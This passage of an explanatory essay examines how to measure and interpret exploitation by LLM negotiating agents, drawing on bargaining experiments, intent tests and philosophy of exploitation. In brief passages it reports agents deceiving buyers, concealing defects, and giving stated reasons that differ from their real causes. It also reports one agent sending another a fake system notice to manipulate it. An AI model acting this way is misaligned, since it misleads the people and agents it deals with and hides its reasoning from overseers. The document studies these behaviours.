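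Anthropic could assign models at random but could not control which sales took place. It warns that its price estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. For example, an agent that finds a buyer who values the item more can charge a higher price without taking a larger share of the surplus.

Prices also don't measure everything gained by Opus users, who completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Extra deals can create new surplus, but when two people want the same item, one person's extra deal may be one that the other lost. Not every deal had a price. One agent offered a free day with its user's dog, and another employee's agent accepted. Both people may have gained a lot, but the terms don't show how much.

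### What participants noticed

In a survey, participants saw the results of all four markets and rated individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The fairness ratings for Opus and Haiku were nearly identical, at 4.05 and 4.06.

These averages do not rule out unfair deals, because opposite ratings cancel. Suppose 1 means unfair to the seller and 7 means unfair to the buyer. If people rated an agent's sales at 5 and its purchases at 3, its overall average would be 4 even though it seemed to take too much in both roles. Averaging the ratings for sales and purchases separately, or averaging their distance from 4, would reveal this.

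Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people were equally likely to prefer either. But the sample is too small to rule out a preference. Even if 70% of all such users would prefer their Opus result, a sample of 28 would not give a statistically significant result about half the time.

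People may also have noticed the prices without caring much about them. The four markets produced 782 deals, nearly three sales and three purchases per person in each market. At the estimated price differences, having Opus was worth about $15 per person in better prices, and getting the right snowboard could easily matter more than that. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for a similar service, so many of them thought they had gained overall, though others may have gained more.

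The survey therefore shows how people felt about their results, which prices cannot. It does not measure whether they got a fair share, because they didn't know the other side's limits either. People may instead judge fairness by how the agents reached the deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people seemed to trade by "unwritten" fairness rules, whereas agents designed to maximise surplus often had their offers rejected. The paper recommends evaluating negotiating agents on their strategic behavior as well as on the number of deals they make and the surplus they achieve.

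The $65 bike sale shows that a fair-sounding procedure doesn't always give a fair share. The seller's agent asked for about $75, Rowan's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference. The resulting price was the midpoint between two offers the agents chose, whereas the Nash price is the midpoint between the two people's limits. If the seller's agent had opened at $95, splitting the difference would have given $75.

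### Ranking books in Project Swap

Anthropic published a more controlled follow-up, Project Swap, in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then represented each employee on an open trading floor, where it could pitch their book, haggle and make deals with other agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy reading over the summer.

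Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's. The agents agreed with their users about which book was better in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or roughly 27. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two of the books for its user would still pick the wrong one 39% of the time.

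The rankings measure value separately from what the agent believes. In Project Deal, the same interview instructed the agent and recorded what the user wanted, so a misunderstanding there could affect both the deal and the benchmark. A separate ranking lets researchers tell whether someone got a disappointing book because the agent misunderstood their tastes or because it bargained badly. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their users.

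An exploitation index should therefore calculate payoffs from the users' own preferences. Suppose Dana prefers her mystery novel to Lee's travel book, but her agent believes the opposite and agrees to swap. If Lee also prefers the mystery, both agents appear to have made a good trade, but Lee gains and Dana loses by their own rankings.

In the dozens of reruns, an agent's model mattered more than its instructions. This agrees with Project Deal, where instructions to be aggressive had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

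Participants in Project Deal had to judge the result of each market themselves, which would be impractical for dozens of markets. Researchers can use a ranking made in advance to score any number of reruns, if it covers the books on offer. They can then change one side's model, keep everyone's tastes the same, and see who ends up with a book they like less. Reruns average out luck in the bargaining, but they always involve the same readers, so they can't show how people with other tastes would fare.

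Rankings are enough to identify some bad outcomes. If two people each prefer the other's book to their own, they have missed a swap that would benefit both. If only one of them does, that person envies the other. But the Nash solution requires knowing how strongly someone prefers one book to another, which a ranking does not show. Suppose a reader gets their third choice when the fair outcome would have been their first. They have lost 20% of their fair payoff if their top three books are worth 10, 9 and 8 to them, but 90% if the books are worth 10, 3 and 1.

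Researchers could learn more by asking people about their preferences between gambles, which Nash's theory assumes they have. They might ask what chance of getting the favourite book, and otherwise the least favourite, would be as good as getting the fourth choice for certain. For ten books, this takes eight questions. The list would also have to include the book each person brought, because they keep it if their agent makes no deal.

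## What besides exploitation can raise the score?

An exploitation index scores the result of a negotiation, and that result depends on both sides. Take the desk whose owner would accept $40 and whose buyer would pay up to $80, so that the Nash price is $60. Suppose the seller's agent always starts at $75, lowers its price by $5 each time the buyer refuses, and stops at $60. One buyer keeps refusing until the price reaches $60, while another accepts the opening price of $75.

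| | Buyer who waits | Buyer who accepts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's asks | $75, $70, $65, $60 | $75 |
| Final price | $60 | $75 |
| Seller's surplus | $20 | $35 |
| Seller's score | 0% | +75% |
| Buyer's score | 0% | −75% |

The agent used the same rule both times and would have sold to either buyer for $60. By the index's definition it exploited the hasty buyer, but we can't tell from the score whether the agent, its partner or the experimenter's setup of the game was the cause.

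Zhang and colleagues found that stronger agents take more from weaker ones. The same trend could appear even if stronger agents treated every partner alike, because weaker models may accept bad offers more readily.

### Mistakes by the partner

Some agents give away more than they need to. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues compared 216 people with LLM agents and with a program that estimated the other players' values from their decisions. Groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours.

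With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o agents achieved 62%, but they traded very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one. The LLM agents often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other LLM agents usually accepted. The program asked for more chips than it gave. Other players often refused, but it still achieved up to 80% of the possible gain.

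Suppose a player who values blue chips at 20 cents offers five of them for two green ones. The player gains nothing, because both bundles are worth $1 to them. A partner who values blue chips at 90 cents gains $3.50 by accepting, which is well above a fair share of the trade, even though the partner didn't ask for anything.

Qian and colleagues never mixed different kinds of players, so their results don't show how much the program would have taken from the LLM agents. When all the agents are generous, their concessions may cancel out and leave the average score near zero. The same generosity towards a tougher partner would raise that partner's score. The LLMs in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less.

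Newer models still make outright mistakes. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer that valued an item at $41.40 and tried to accept a price of $55, even though it had concluded in its private explanation that it should refuse. The seller's cost was $35, so a fair split would have given each side $3.20. The sale would have given the seller $20, but a safeguard blocked it. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss in 13 of 270 negotiations, but never when it knew the other side's limit.

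Some roles also make mistakes more likely. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu found, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. In the other 29, the seller charged less than its costs. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer has to estimate uncertain sales. A seller could therefore get a high score because its partner had a harder calculation to make.

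An experimenter can remove such mistakes by using a program as the partner, as TERMS-Bench does in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The program has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance. It follows fixed rules for accepting offers, making new ones and walking away, and it never accepts a price beyond its limit. GPT-5.2 writes its messages but does not affect its prices. Every agent faces the same 1,800 negotiations, half as a buyer and half as a seller.

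The level of the scores still depends on the program. When a deal was possible, all twelve of the newer models averaged more than half the surplus, from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the benchmark is an equal split, they all exploited the program. But a more stubborn program would presumably have lowered all the scores, so a scripted partner is better for comparing agents than for judging whether any of them takes too much.

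### Opening offers

The first number proposed in a negotiation can affect the score more than what the parties want. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had copies of a Qwen3 model negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model and warranty. The agents understood their partners' priorities, but in 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price mostly followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

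A fair deal depends on the negotiators' priorities. Under the Nash solution, a buyer who cares more about the warranty than the price might pay extra for a better warranty. If the price follows the opening offer instead of these priorities, two negotiations can end at the same price but have very different scores.

*The Illusion of Rationality* reports a similar pattern in 100 sales between copies of each of two models. The correlation between the first offer and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers often opened at a round number such as 50, whatever the item had cost them. Suppose two sellers with costs of $20 and $40 both open at $50, and a buyer who would pay $70 accepts each time. The fair prices are the midpoints, $45 and $55, so the first seller gets $5 more than the fair price and the second gets $5 less.

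In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the opening offer affects the final price or is only correlated with it. They told some sellers to open above their target price, and in a third condition they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table shows the seller's average result on a scale where 0 is the lowest acceptable price, 1 is the target price, and an equal split is about 0.29.

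| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The instruction raised the Llama 3 sellers' share from about half of an equal share to nearly three times as much. Warning the buyers reversed only part of that increase. These are older models, but the experiment shows how much the score can change while both sides keep the same model.

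Takenami and colleagues also kept the seller's model the same and changed the buyer's. Models trained to reason at length were less affected by a high opening offer, so a seller's success with this tactic depends partly on the buyer's model.

An experimenter can test how much of a score comes from the opening by supplying the first offers and letting the agents continue. If an agent does much better when it chooses its own opening, the extra gain comes from how it bargains. But if it opens high because of an instruction in the prompt, or if it always opens at $50, the score is weaker evidence of how it treats its partner.

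### Role and turn order

Two copies of the same model can get very different scores because one of them speaks first. Erdogan and colleagues had copies bargain over a single item, and each side knew both limits. The last message could only accept or reject an offer. The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals, and two averages calculated from it.

| Model and message limit | Seller starts | Buyer starts | Average for whoever starts | Average for sellers |
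|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages | 97.3% | 0.4% | 98% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages | 74.5% | 32.6% | 71% | 54% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 98.7% | 17.4% | 91% | 58% |

In a two-message negotiation, the agent that starts makes the only offer, and the other must accept it or get nothing. A GPT-5.1 seller therefore scored 95% above an equal share or 99% below it, depending only on who started. A longer negotiation reduced the advantage of starting for GPT-5.1, but Grok 4.7 kept most of it even with six messages.

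Turn order had much less effect in Liang and Xu's negotiations, which could last up to ten rounds. Buyers averaged 54% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 53% when they didn't. An advantage from starting in one game may therefore not carry over to another.

Roles can matter for other reasons too. In the car negotiations, the same LLM gave way more as a seller than as a buyer. When buyer and seller wanted different options for features such as the car's model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

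Self-play reveals these effects because both players are equally capable. To cancel the effects out when two different models play, the models should swap payoffs as well as roles, and each should open some games in each role. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, the seller always opened, so the experiment can't separate the advantage of selling from the advantage of speaking first.

Subtracting a self-play score from a score against another model is less reliable. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Qwen3-Max buyers got 91% of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers but only 61% from Gemini-3-Pro sellers. Much of the 91% came from how easily Qwen3-Max gave way as a seller, so it is a poor measure of the advantage of being the buyer against other models.

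### Instructions

A hard bargainer may simply be following its prompt. Liang and Xu found that prompted patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus, but only 14% of the total variation in buyers' shares. The four factors they considered (patience, the model's tier, the buyer's level of demand and who made the first offer) together explained 15%. The rest includes differences between providers and between repeated negotiations under the same conditions.

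Patience still had a large effect on the averages. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiated, buyers got about 67% of the surplus if the prompt made them much more patient than the seller, and about 26% if it made the seller much more patient. If an equal split is considered fair, the buyer's share is 34% above the fair share in the first case and 48% below it in the second.

Prompts can also make self-interest the goal. In a trading game, Erdogan and colleagues told agents to get as much as possible for themselves and to consider the partner's gain only when predicting whether it would accept. They also told agents that equal gains were not an objective. A high score in that game shows that an agent did well at the task it was given. *TERMS-Bench* gives its agents a price limit they must respect but restricts their bargaining style less.

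Giving both agents the same prompt removes differences between their instructions, but it doesn't show how either would behave under another prompt. To find that out, the experimenter has to repeat the games with several prompts, including one with an instruction to make a fair deal and one with no mention of fairness. A model that takes too much under all of them has a more general tendency to do so than one that takes too much only when told to maximise its own payoff.

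### What each side knows

Changing what the agents know can alter the score even when their models, instructions and true values stay the same. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models at three levels of information. In the single-item game, agents knew only their own limit, knew their own limit and that a profitable price existed, or knew both limits exactly.

They scored each deal with a normalised Nash product, which is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side gets everything:

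score = 4 × (buyer's surplus × seller's surplus) / (joint surplus)²

When GPT-5.1 agents learned both sides' exact limits instead of only that a deal was possible, they agreed in 93% of four-message negotiations, up from 70%. But their deals became more one-sided, and the average score fell from 0.84 (the score for a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (a 94–6 split scores about 0.23).

With six messages, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. These averages count failed negotiations as zero. Experiments that each used only one level of information could therefore rank these models quite differently, depending on the level.

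What agents knew about each other also changed how much each gained when they traded two resources. Each agent held most of the resource that its partner preferred. In some markets, agent B could demand a more lopsided exchange than agent A could while still leaving both better off. When GPT-6 Sol agents knew each other's exact values instead of only which resource the other preferred, B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum joint gain and A's fell by 22.5%. B would look more exploitative, even though both agents were copies of the same model.

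Knowing more than the other side doesn't always help. In two-message negotiations, Erdogan and colleagues either told only the seller both sides' exact limits or told both sides only that a deal was possible. With all ten models, sellers gained more from knowing the limits when they made the offer themselves. When the buyer made the offer, informed sellers gained no more, or gained less, with nine of the ten. In the car negotiations, where payoffs ran from 0 for no deal to 1 for the ideal one, telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average payoff from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402.

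To test whether a weaker agent loses because it lacks information, an experimenter can give it the missing facts. *TERMS-Bench* measures how far an agent falls short of the best strategy against a programmed opponent, then reveals the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and stance. This closed the whole gap for Claude Opus 4.7, but 98% of the gap remained for GPT-4o-mini, so its main problem was using the information. If two such agents got less than their fair shares, their partners might get the same high score, even though one agent lacked information and the other used it poorly.

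### Failed deals left out of the average

A score that leaves out failed deals counts the partners who accepted a bad offer but not those who refused it. The next table shows how this affects three agents in *TERMS-Bench*. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share of surplus in completed deals | Share with failures counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
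| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

GLM-5.1 takes more than Claude Opus 4.6 when it makes a deal, but slightly less overall because it more often fails to reach one. Their ranking therefore depends on which figure the experimenter reports.

Failed negotiations can also create an apparent gain. The average payoffs in the car negotiations cover only completed deals, and the failure rate rose from 13% to 22% when only the seller learned the buyer's priorities. If failures count as zero, the buyer's apparent gain disappears (the average goes from 0.57 to 0.56), and the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

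### Replacing one side's model

Once the roles, instructions and information are the same, an experimenter can change one model at a time to see which side is responsible for a high score. Suppose a strong seller scores 30% above its fair share against a weak buyer. Here are invented results for all four combinations:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | +30% |
| Weak | Weak | +25% |
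| Strong | Strong | +5% |
| Weak | Strong | 0% |

Replacing the strong seller with a weak one lowers the score by only 5 points, but replacing the weak buyer with a strong one lowers it by 25, so the weak buyer does badly against either seller. An experimenter who tested only the strong seller with the weak buyer might have attributed the whole 30% to the strong seller.

The opposite can also happen. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, changing the seller's model affected the split more than changing the buyer's did.

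Zhang and colleagues' games cover more than 30 models, so they could support a larger version of this test. An experimenter would hold the weaker partner fixed and check whether the score rises with the other agent's rating, then hold the stronger agent fixed and vary its partner. The experimenter could also check whether the two effects add up, as they do in the table, where a strong seller adds 5 points and a weak buyer adds 25. If the strong seller had scored 50% above its fair share against the weak buyer, the 20 points beyond that sum would suggest that it bargained differently with a partner that gave way.

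## Does a high score show intent or wrongdoing?

A high score doesn't show what the seller's agent was trying to do, even if an experimenter has replaced the model on each side in turn and traced the score to the way that agent bargains. An agent intends an outcome if it chooses an action because it expects the action to bring the outcome about. Intent differs from ability, since an agent can try to take too much and fail, and from foresight, since an agent can expect a side effect without acting to cause it.

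### Testing what an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intent that experimenters can apply. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that action were certain to cause the same outcome. In one example, a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys someone else's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would not want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so the damage to the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

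The same reasoning applies to the desk. Its owner would accept as little as $40, and the buyer would pay up to $80. The fair price is $60, but the seller's agent asks $75 and the buyer accepts. The table compares asking $75 with asking $60 for two kinds of agent. A self-interested agent cares only about the seller's surplus. A spiteful agent also wants the buyer to do badly, so its payoff is the seller's surplus minus the buyer's.

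| Agent's action | Self-interested agent's payoff | Spiteful agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Asks $75 | 35 | 30 |
| Asks $60 | 20 | 0 |
| Asks $60, but the experimenter adds $15 to the seller's money | 35 | 15 |
| Asks $60, but the experimenter charges the buyer a $15 fee | 20 | 15 |
| Asks $60, with both the added money and the fee | 35 | 30 |

For the self-interested agent, the added money makes asking $60 as good as asking $75, so it intended to get the money. The fee makes no difference to it, so the buyer's loss was a side effect. For the spiteful agent, asking $60 is as good only with both the added money and the fee, so it intended both its own gain and the buyer's loss. Ward and colleagues count only the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test, so the buyer's loss is not among the self-interested agent's reasons.

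By this definition, an agent that only wants a high payoff doesn't intend its partner's shortfall. Lawyers also use a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. In a sale, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, so a seller who knows this indirectly intends the buyer's loss.

An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him when he ran him over. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know the buyer's limit can intend to get $75 for the desk without intending to exceed a fair share, because it doesn't know what the fair share is.

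### Why payoffs are not enough

Suppose two agents are selling identical desks, each with a minimum price of $40 and a buyer who would pay up to $80. One agent knows both limits and tries to take almost all of the gain by demanding $79. Its buyer walks away, so it scores 100% below its fair share. The other agent wrongly believes that its buyer would pay $110, so it asks for $75, which it thinks is the fair price, and gets it. That agent scores 75% above its fair share even though it was trying to be fair.

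More games would not necessarily reveal a negotiator's intent. In the video game CoinRun, a player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent learned to get there reliably. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had never intended to get the coin, which nobody could have worked out from its training scores.

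They propose a behavioural test for cases like this, in which the experimenter secures an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent still acts the same way. For example, they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

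Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and prefers one action to another only when it is strictly better. Real agents may not meet these conditions. For example, a seller's agent that is guaranteed $75 has no reason to ask for less, so it might keep asking $75. An experimenter could avoid this problem by guaranteeing the $75 only if the desk sells, which makes a lower price the safer choice. If the agent still asks $75, it may be following a fixed rule, like the seller's agent that always opens at $75 and comes down in steps of $5.

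The test can also give the wrong answer when the change affects the agent in some other way. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. More plausibly, the extra sentence drew GPT-4's attention to the danger. A negotiating agent might likewise lower its price because an offer of guaranteed money made it suspect that its fairness was being tested.

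### People who want to exploit but can't work out how

Economists have tried to separate intent from ability in people. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had groups of three divide a prize by majority vote. One player proposes a division, which passes if at least one other player supports it. If it fails, another round may follow with a new proposer. If the last proposal fails, everyone gets a default payoff. A selfish proposer should therefore offer a share only to the weak partner, the one of the other two who expects less if the proposal fails.

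The weak partner is obvious in a single round, because it is the player with the lower default payoff. With more rounds, it can be hard to find. Suppose players A, B and C divide a dollar, propose in that order, and have default payoffs of 20, 30 and 50 cents. C seems to be in the strongest position, but we can check this by working backwards:

- In the third round, C needs one vote. A's costs 20 cents and B's costs 30, so C would give A 20 cents and keep 80.
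- In the second round, B knows this. A expects 20 cents and C expects 80, so B would give A 20 cents, keep 80 and leave C with nothing.
- In the first round, C therefore expects nothing if the proposal fails. A can offer C almost nothing and keep nearly the whole dollar.

Agranov and colleagues ran games of one, two and three rounds with students at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine. They distinguished three conditions for proposers to exploit weak partners as the theory predicts. Proposers must want to take as much as they can (exploitative intent), proposers must be able to find the weak partner and judge the right offer (exploitative ability), and weak partners must realise they are weak. The table covers proposals that gave a real share to only one other player.

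| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech proposals that chose the weak partner | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| Proposer's average share in those deals | 77% | 69% | just over 50% |
| Those deals that split the prize equally | 9% | 7% | 62% |
| Irvine proposals that chose the weak partner | 99% | about a third | 54% |

The three-round figure for Irvine comes from games in which players knew who would propose next. The figure fell to 31%, worse than choosing at random, when players had only partial information about who would propose next.

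In the one-round games, most proposers were willing to exploit a weak partner when they could see who it was. If proposers split equally in the longer games only because they disliked taking too much, equal splits should have been just as common in the one-round games. Nor were most Caltech proposers generous in three-round games, since they still left one player with nothing.

An equal split can even be the selfish choice for a proposer who doesn't know what the partner will accept. Suppose the proposer thinks that the partner's minimum is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some limit of at least half the prize. Offering more raises the chance of acceptance in proportion but leaves less for the proposer. If the proposer expects a share d when the offer fails, the best offer is

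partner's share = (1 − d) / 2

A proposer who expects to get nothing if the proposal fails should offer half, and one who expects 20% should offer 40%. Responders also began to care about fairness as the games got harder. Agranov and colleagues found that proposers' offers to weak partners were close to optimal given how people voted.

A low exploitation score doesn't rule out exploitative intent, because an agent may offer a fair split when it can't tell how much it could get away with. Caltech students, who score higher in mathematics on average, found the weak partner in two-round games far more often than Irvine students did. Yet when the weak partner was obvious, the proposers' average shares were similar, at 77% and 70%. The trend Zhang and colleagues found could have a similar explanation, with more capable models taking more from weaker ones because they are better at seeing where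 they can, without being any more inclined to.

### Trying the same design on models

An experimenter could give LLM agents the same games and add a version that tells the proposer who the weak partner is and what that partner would accept. The other two players could be programs that always accept an offer at or above a known minimum, so that the proposer doesn't have to guess how well they reason. Here are invented results for two models:

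| Share the proposer asks for | One round | Three rounds | Three rounds, weak partner revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 52% | 91% |
| Model Y | 54% | 52% | 53% |

Both models look equally fair in the ordinary three-round game. But X takes nearly everything once it knows who is weak, which suggests that it looked fair before only because the game was difficult. Y leaves its partner almost half even when it could take more. The experiment would also need a control, such as an equally long but irrelevant hint, because any extra text might change the offer.

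Two experiments on models already come close to this, with different results. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling games, knowing the other side's limit led agents to make final offers that were less favourable to themselves by 13% to 21% of the surplus. This doesn't look like an intent to take as much as possible. But when Erdogan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 agents both limits, their deals became more one-sided. A model may behave differently in different games, so a single game can't establish what it tends to intend.

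### Lies and hidden facts

A lie seems to be better evidence of intent than a high price. An agent might ask a high price by mistake, but it has little reason to misstate its costs unless it wants the other side to believe the false figure. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, and with all of them the better-informed agents scored only 1.01 to 1.26 out of 4 for honesty. These agents still got only 28% to 42% of the surplus, so if they were trying to exploit their partners, they failed.

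These honesty scores are themselves uncertain because another model, GPT-5.2, assigned them. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but applied a different threshold between misleading and lying. To check the scores against human judgement, one of the researchers rated only 20 trials. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often any of them lied.

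Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether the messages affected the price by letting agents exchange only numbers. With GPT-5.2 on both sides, this cut the uninformed buyer's advantage by about half, so the sellers who had written misleading messages did better without messages.

The messages mattered differently for the Qwen3-8B agents, which became less honest when trained only to maximise their payoff. Without messages, trained buyers lost nearly all of the price reduction they had gained. Trained sellers relied on aggressive offers instead. They kept their high prices without messages, but in one setting the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

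Someone looking for lies in transcripts could miss this second kind of exploitation. In one example, a model trained to play both roles wrote almost the same pleasantries as the untrained model, but its offers went past the other side's limit.

An agent can also mislead without stating anything false. In a simulated car sale in *The Point of No Return* (2026), the seller's agent privately knows a truck's defects. The buyer's agent asks about them one at a time, and the seller's agent chooses whether to disclose each one. The deception often consists of playing down a problem or giving vague reassurance.

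Hidden defects also affect the calculation of a fair share. Suppose a truck with a hidden oil leak sells for $18,500. The seller would accept $15,000, and the buyer would pay $20,000 for a sound truck but only $17,000 if they knew about the leak. Based on what the buyer believed, the fair price is $17,500 and the seller got $1,000 too much. Based on what the truck was worth to the buyer, the fair price is $16,000, the seller got $2,500 too much, and the buyer would have been better off walking away. An index that uses the buyer's stated limit without adjusting for the defect therefore understates the gain from concealment.

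Ward and colleagues' test could show whether a seller's agent made a false claim to get a better price. If the agent stops making the claim when it knows that the buyer can't read its messages or already believes the claim, it was probably using the claim to change the buyer's beliefs. If it keeps making the claim, it may only be imitating how sellers talk.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

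Many of these experiments record an agent's private reasoning. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) show why it is risky to infer the agent's intentions from that record. They studied the opposite of exploitation, whether models act as if they care how other models fare. They call this welfare regard and define it as a disposition to consider another's possible benefit or harm for its own sake. They tested five models in seven settings, such as managing another agent, sharing computing time with one or running experiments on one.

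All five models sometimes comforted or helped other agents. Claude Opus 4.8's behavior counted as welfare regard 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the others. But Cassel and colleagues call this apparent regard because they can't show that concern for the other agent caused it. The models might be following human manners, avoiding anything that resembles distress, or being helpful out of general habit.

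One experiment separated the cause of the behaviour from the model's explanation of it. Opus 4.8 could share resources with another agent, and the researchers varied that agent's real model and its label independently. The label had a clear effect on how often Opus shared, but the real model did not. Opus shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, and only 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5.

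Opus rarely gave the label as its reason. In 76% of sessions with an agent labelled as Claude, it said it shared to maximise efficiency. In 87% of sessions with other labels, it said it kept the resources to focus on its own task. It also did not seem to think Claude agents were more capable, since it rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about 75 out of 100 each. For every model except Kimi K3, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, so Opus might have mentioned the label more often in its full reasoning.

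The same gap could appear in a negotiation if an agent wrote that it was making a fair offer while its price depended on which company built its partner. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers with GPT agents than to those with Claude agents. An experimenter could check for this by repeating a sale and changing only the partner's label. A private note about exploiting the buyer's ignorance also doesn't prove that the ignorance affected the price. To test that, the experimenter has to change what the buyer knows.

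Varying the supposed cause in steps also helps. Opus 4.8, while monitoring other agents' conversations, could step in when one agent was abusive to another, but this meant leaving other conversations unchecked. In the conversations where the number left unchecked affected its choice, it always stepped in when that number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. It also helped a struggling agent much more often when that agent expressed strong distress. Real concern would produce both patterns, but it would not explain the effect of the label. To test for exploitation, an experimenter might tell the seller's agent that the buyer needs the desk this month, this week or tonight. If the asking price rises with each step, the agent is probably using the buyer's urgency.

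Sometimes the evidence of intent is much plainer. When two agents shared a queue for computing time, a Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake system notice saying that the simulation was over and that it should run a clean-up command, in an attempt to free space in the queue. Agents that received such messages generally recognised the trick, so an exploitation index would have recorded no gain.

### Can a deal that helps both sides be wrong?

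Even clear evidence that an agent meant to get a high price wouldn't show that it did anything wrong, since most sellers want a high price. To call its gain exploitation in the ordinary sense, we also need to know what makes gaining an advantage wrong.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be wrongful exploitation even if both sides consent and gain. In a typical example, a driver stuck in a snowstorm would pay up to $1,000 to avoid a night in the cold. A tow costs the truck's owner $50 to provide and usually sells for $100. The owner asks for $300 and the driver agrees. The driver is far better off than with no tow, but many people would still say the owner took advantage.

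An exploitation index based on the Nash solution gives the opposite result. The midpoint between $50 and $1,000 is $525, so by the index the owner got $225 less than a fair share and the driver took too much. Wertheimer compared the price with what a competitive market would produce, and by that standard the owner took $200 too much. The Nash benchmark treats the driver's desperation as part of the value to be divided, while Wertheimer's approach is meant to stop the owner from profiting from it.

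One objection is that the owner could have stayed at home. If that would have been permissible, it seems odd to call towing the car for $300 worse, since the driver preferred it. Matt Zwolinski has defended high prices in emergencies with this kind of argument. One could reply that people who choose to deal with each other take on duties of fairness that they don't owe to strangers. If so, the owner may do wrong by charging $300 even though staying at home would have been worse for the driver.

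Other critics doubt that a market price is the right standard. When many workers are desperate for jobs, a competitive market can produce very low wages, and calling those wages fair seems to miss the problem. Ruth Sample argues that exploitation is wrong because it fails to respect the other person. Mikhail Valdman argues that it is wrong to take an excessive benefit from someone who can't reasonably refuse. On Valdman's view, the stranded driver has a complaint, but someone who overpays for a desk they could easily do without probably doesn't.

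An index based only on the parties' limits can't show whether a high score reflects wrongdoing. A buyer may be willing to pay $80 for a desk because they love it or because they will lose their job without one tonight, and the score is the same either way. To judge that, we would have to know why the buyer was willing to pay that much, what they understood and whether they could have said no.

In most of these experiments, nobody can lose anything real. Cassel and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models have interests that others could harm. If they don't, an agent that takes every item from a copy of itself wrongs no one. Its score still matters as a sign of what the agent might do with people's money.

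### Loyalty to the client and honesty to the other side

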